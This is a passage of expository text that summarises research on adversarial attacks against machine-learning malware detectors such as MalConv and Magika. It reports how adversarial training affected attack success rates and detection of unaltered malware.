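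Adversarial training also reduced Magika's clean accuracy as the training budget grew, but it protected the model only against attacks within that budget. Protection could have carried over to larger budgets in Lucas and colleagues' work because they attacked the model during training and used working files. MalConv's structure may also have helped. It keeps only the highest score for each filter, so once the network has learned to ignore one window of misleading bytes, more windows of the same kind add little.

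They also tried a perturbation called Greedy, which overwrites the most influential bytes, up to 1% of the file, without keeping the program valid. Training on it lowered the success rate of the Disp attack by 26 percentage points, IPR by 16 and Kreuk by 36, but it also lowered detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 86%. As with PDF files, training on examples that no working program could match gave some protection but hurt performance on unaltered files more than training on realistic examples did.

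A model trained on all three real attacks limited each one's success rate to between 13% and 21%, and detected 91.2% of unaltered malware. The training also helped against a separate set of changes to file structure that the model had not seen. The model recognised 49% of these altered files, compared with 23% for the original model.

The 2024 comparison *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models* tested five attacks on MalConv and on a gradient-boosted tree detector, using Windows files from 2021 onwards. MalConv, which was trained on older files, missed 38% of the unaltered malware, and the tree detector missed 13%. GAMMA was the most effective attack and moved files furthest from the originals. The two least effective attacks, which fill header bytes and unused space, stayed closest to the originals.

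A budget small enough to exclude GAMMA would have made the trees look much safer than they were, since the other attacks had much less effect on them. It would not have made MalConv look much safer, because MalConv missed thousands more files under each of the five attacks. Distance alone doesn't explain GAMMA's success, because GAMMA also differs from the other attacks in adding content from benign programs. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Sleipnir2, Disp fooled the ordinary MalConv more often than Slack did, although Disp moved files only half as far.
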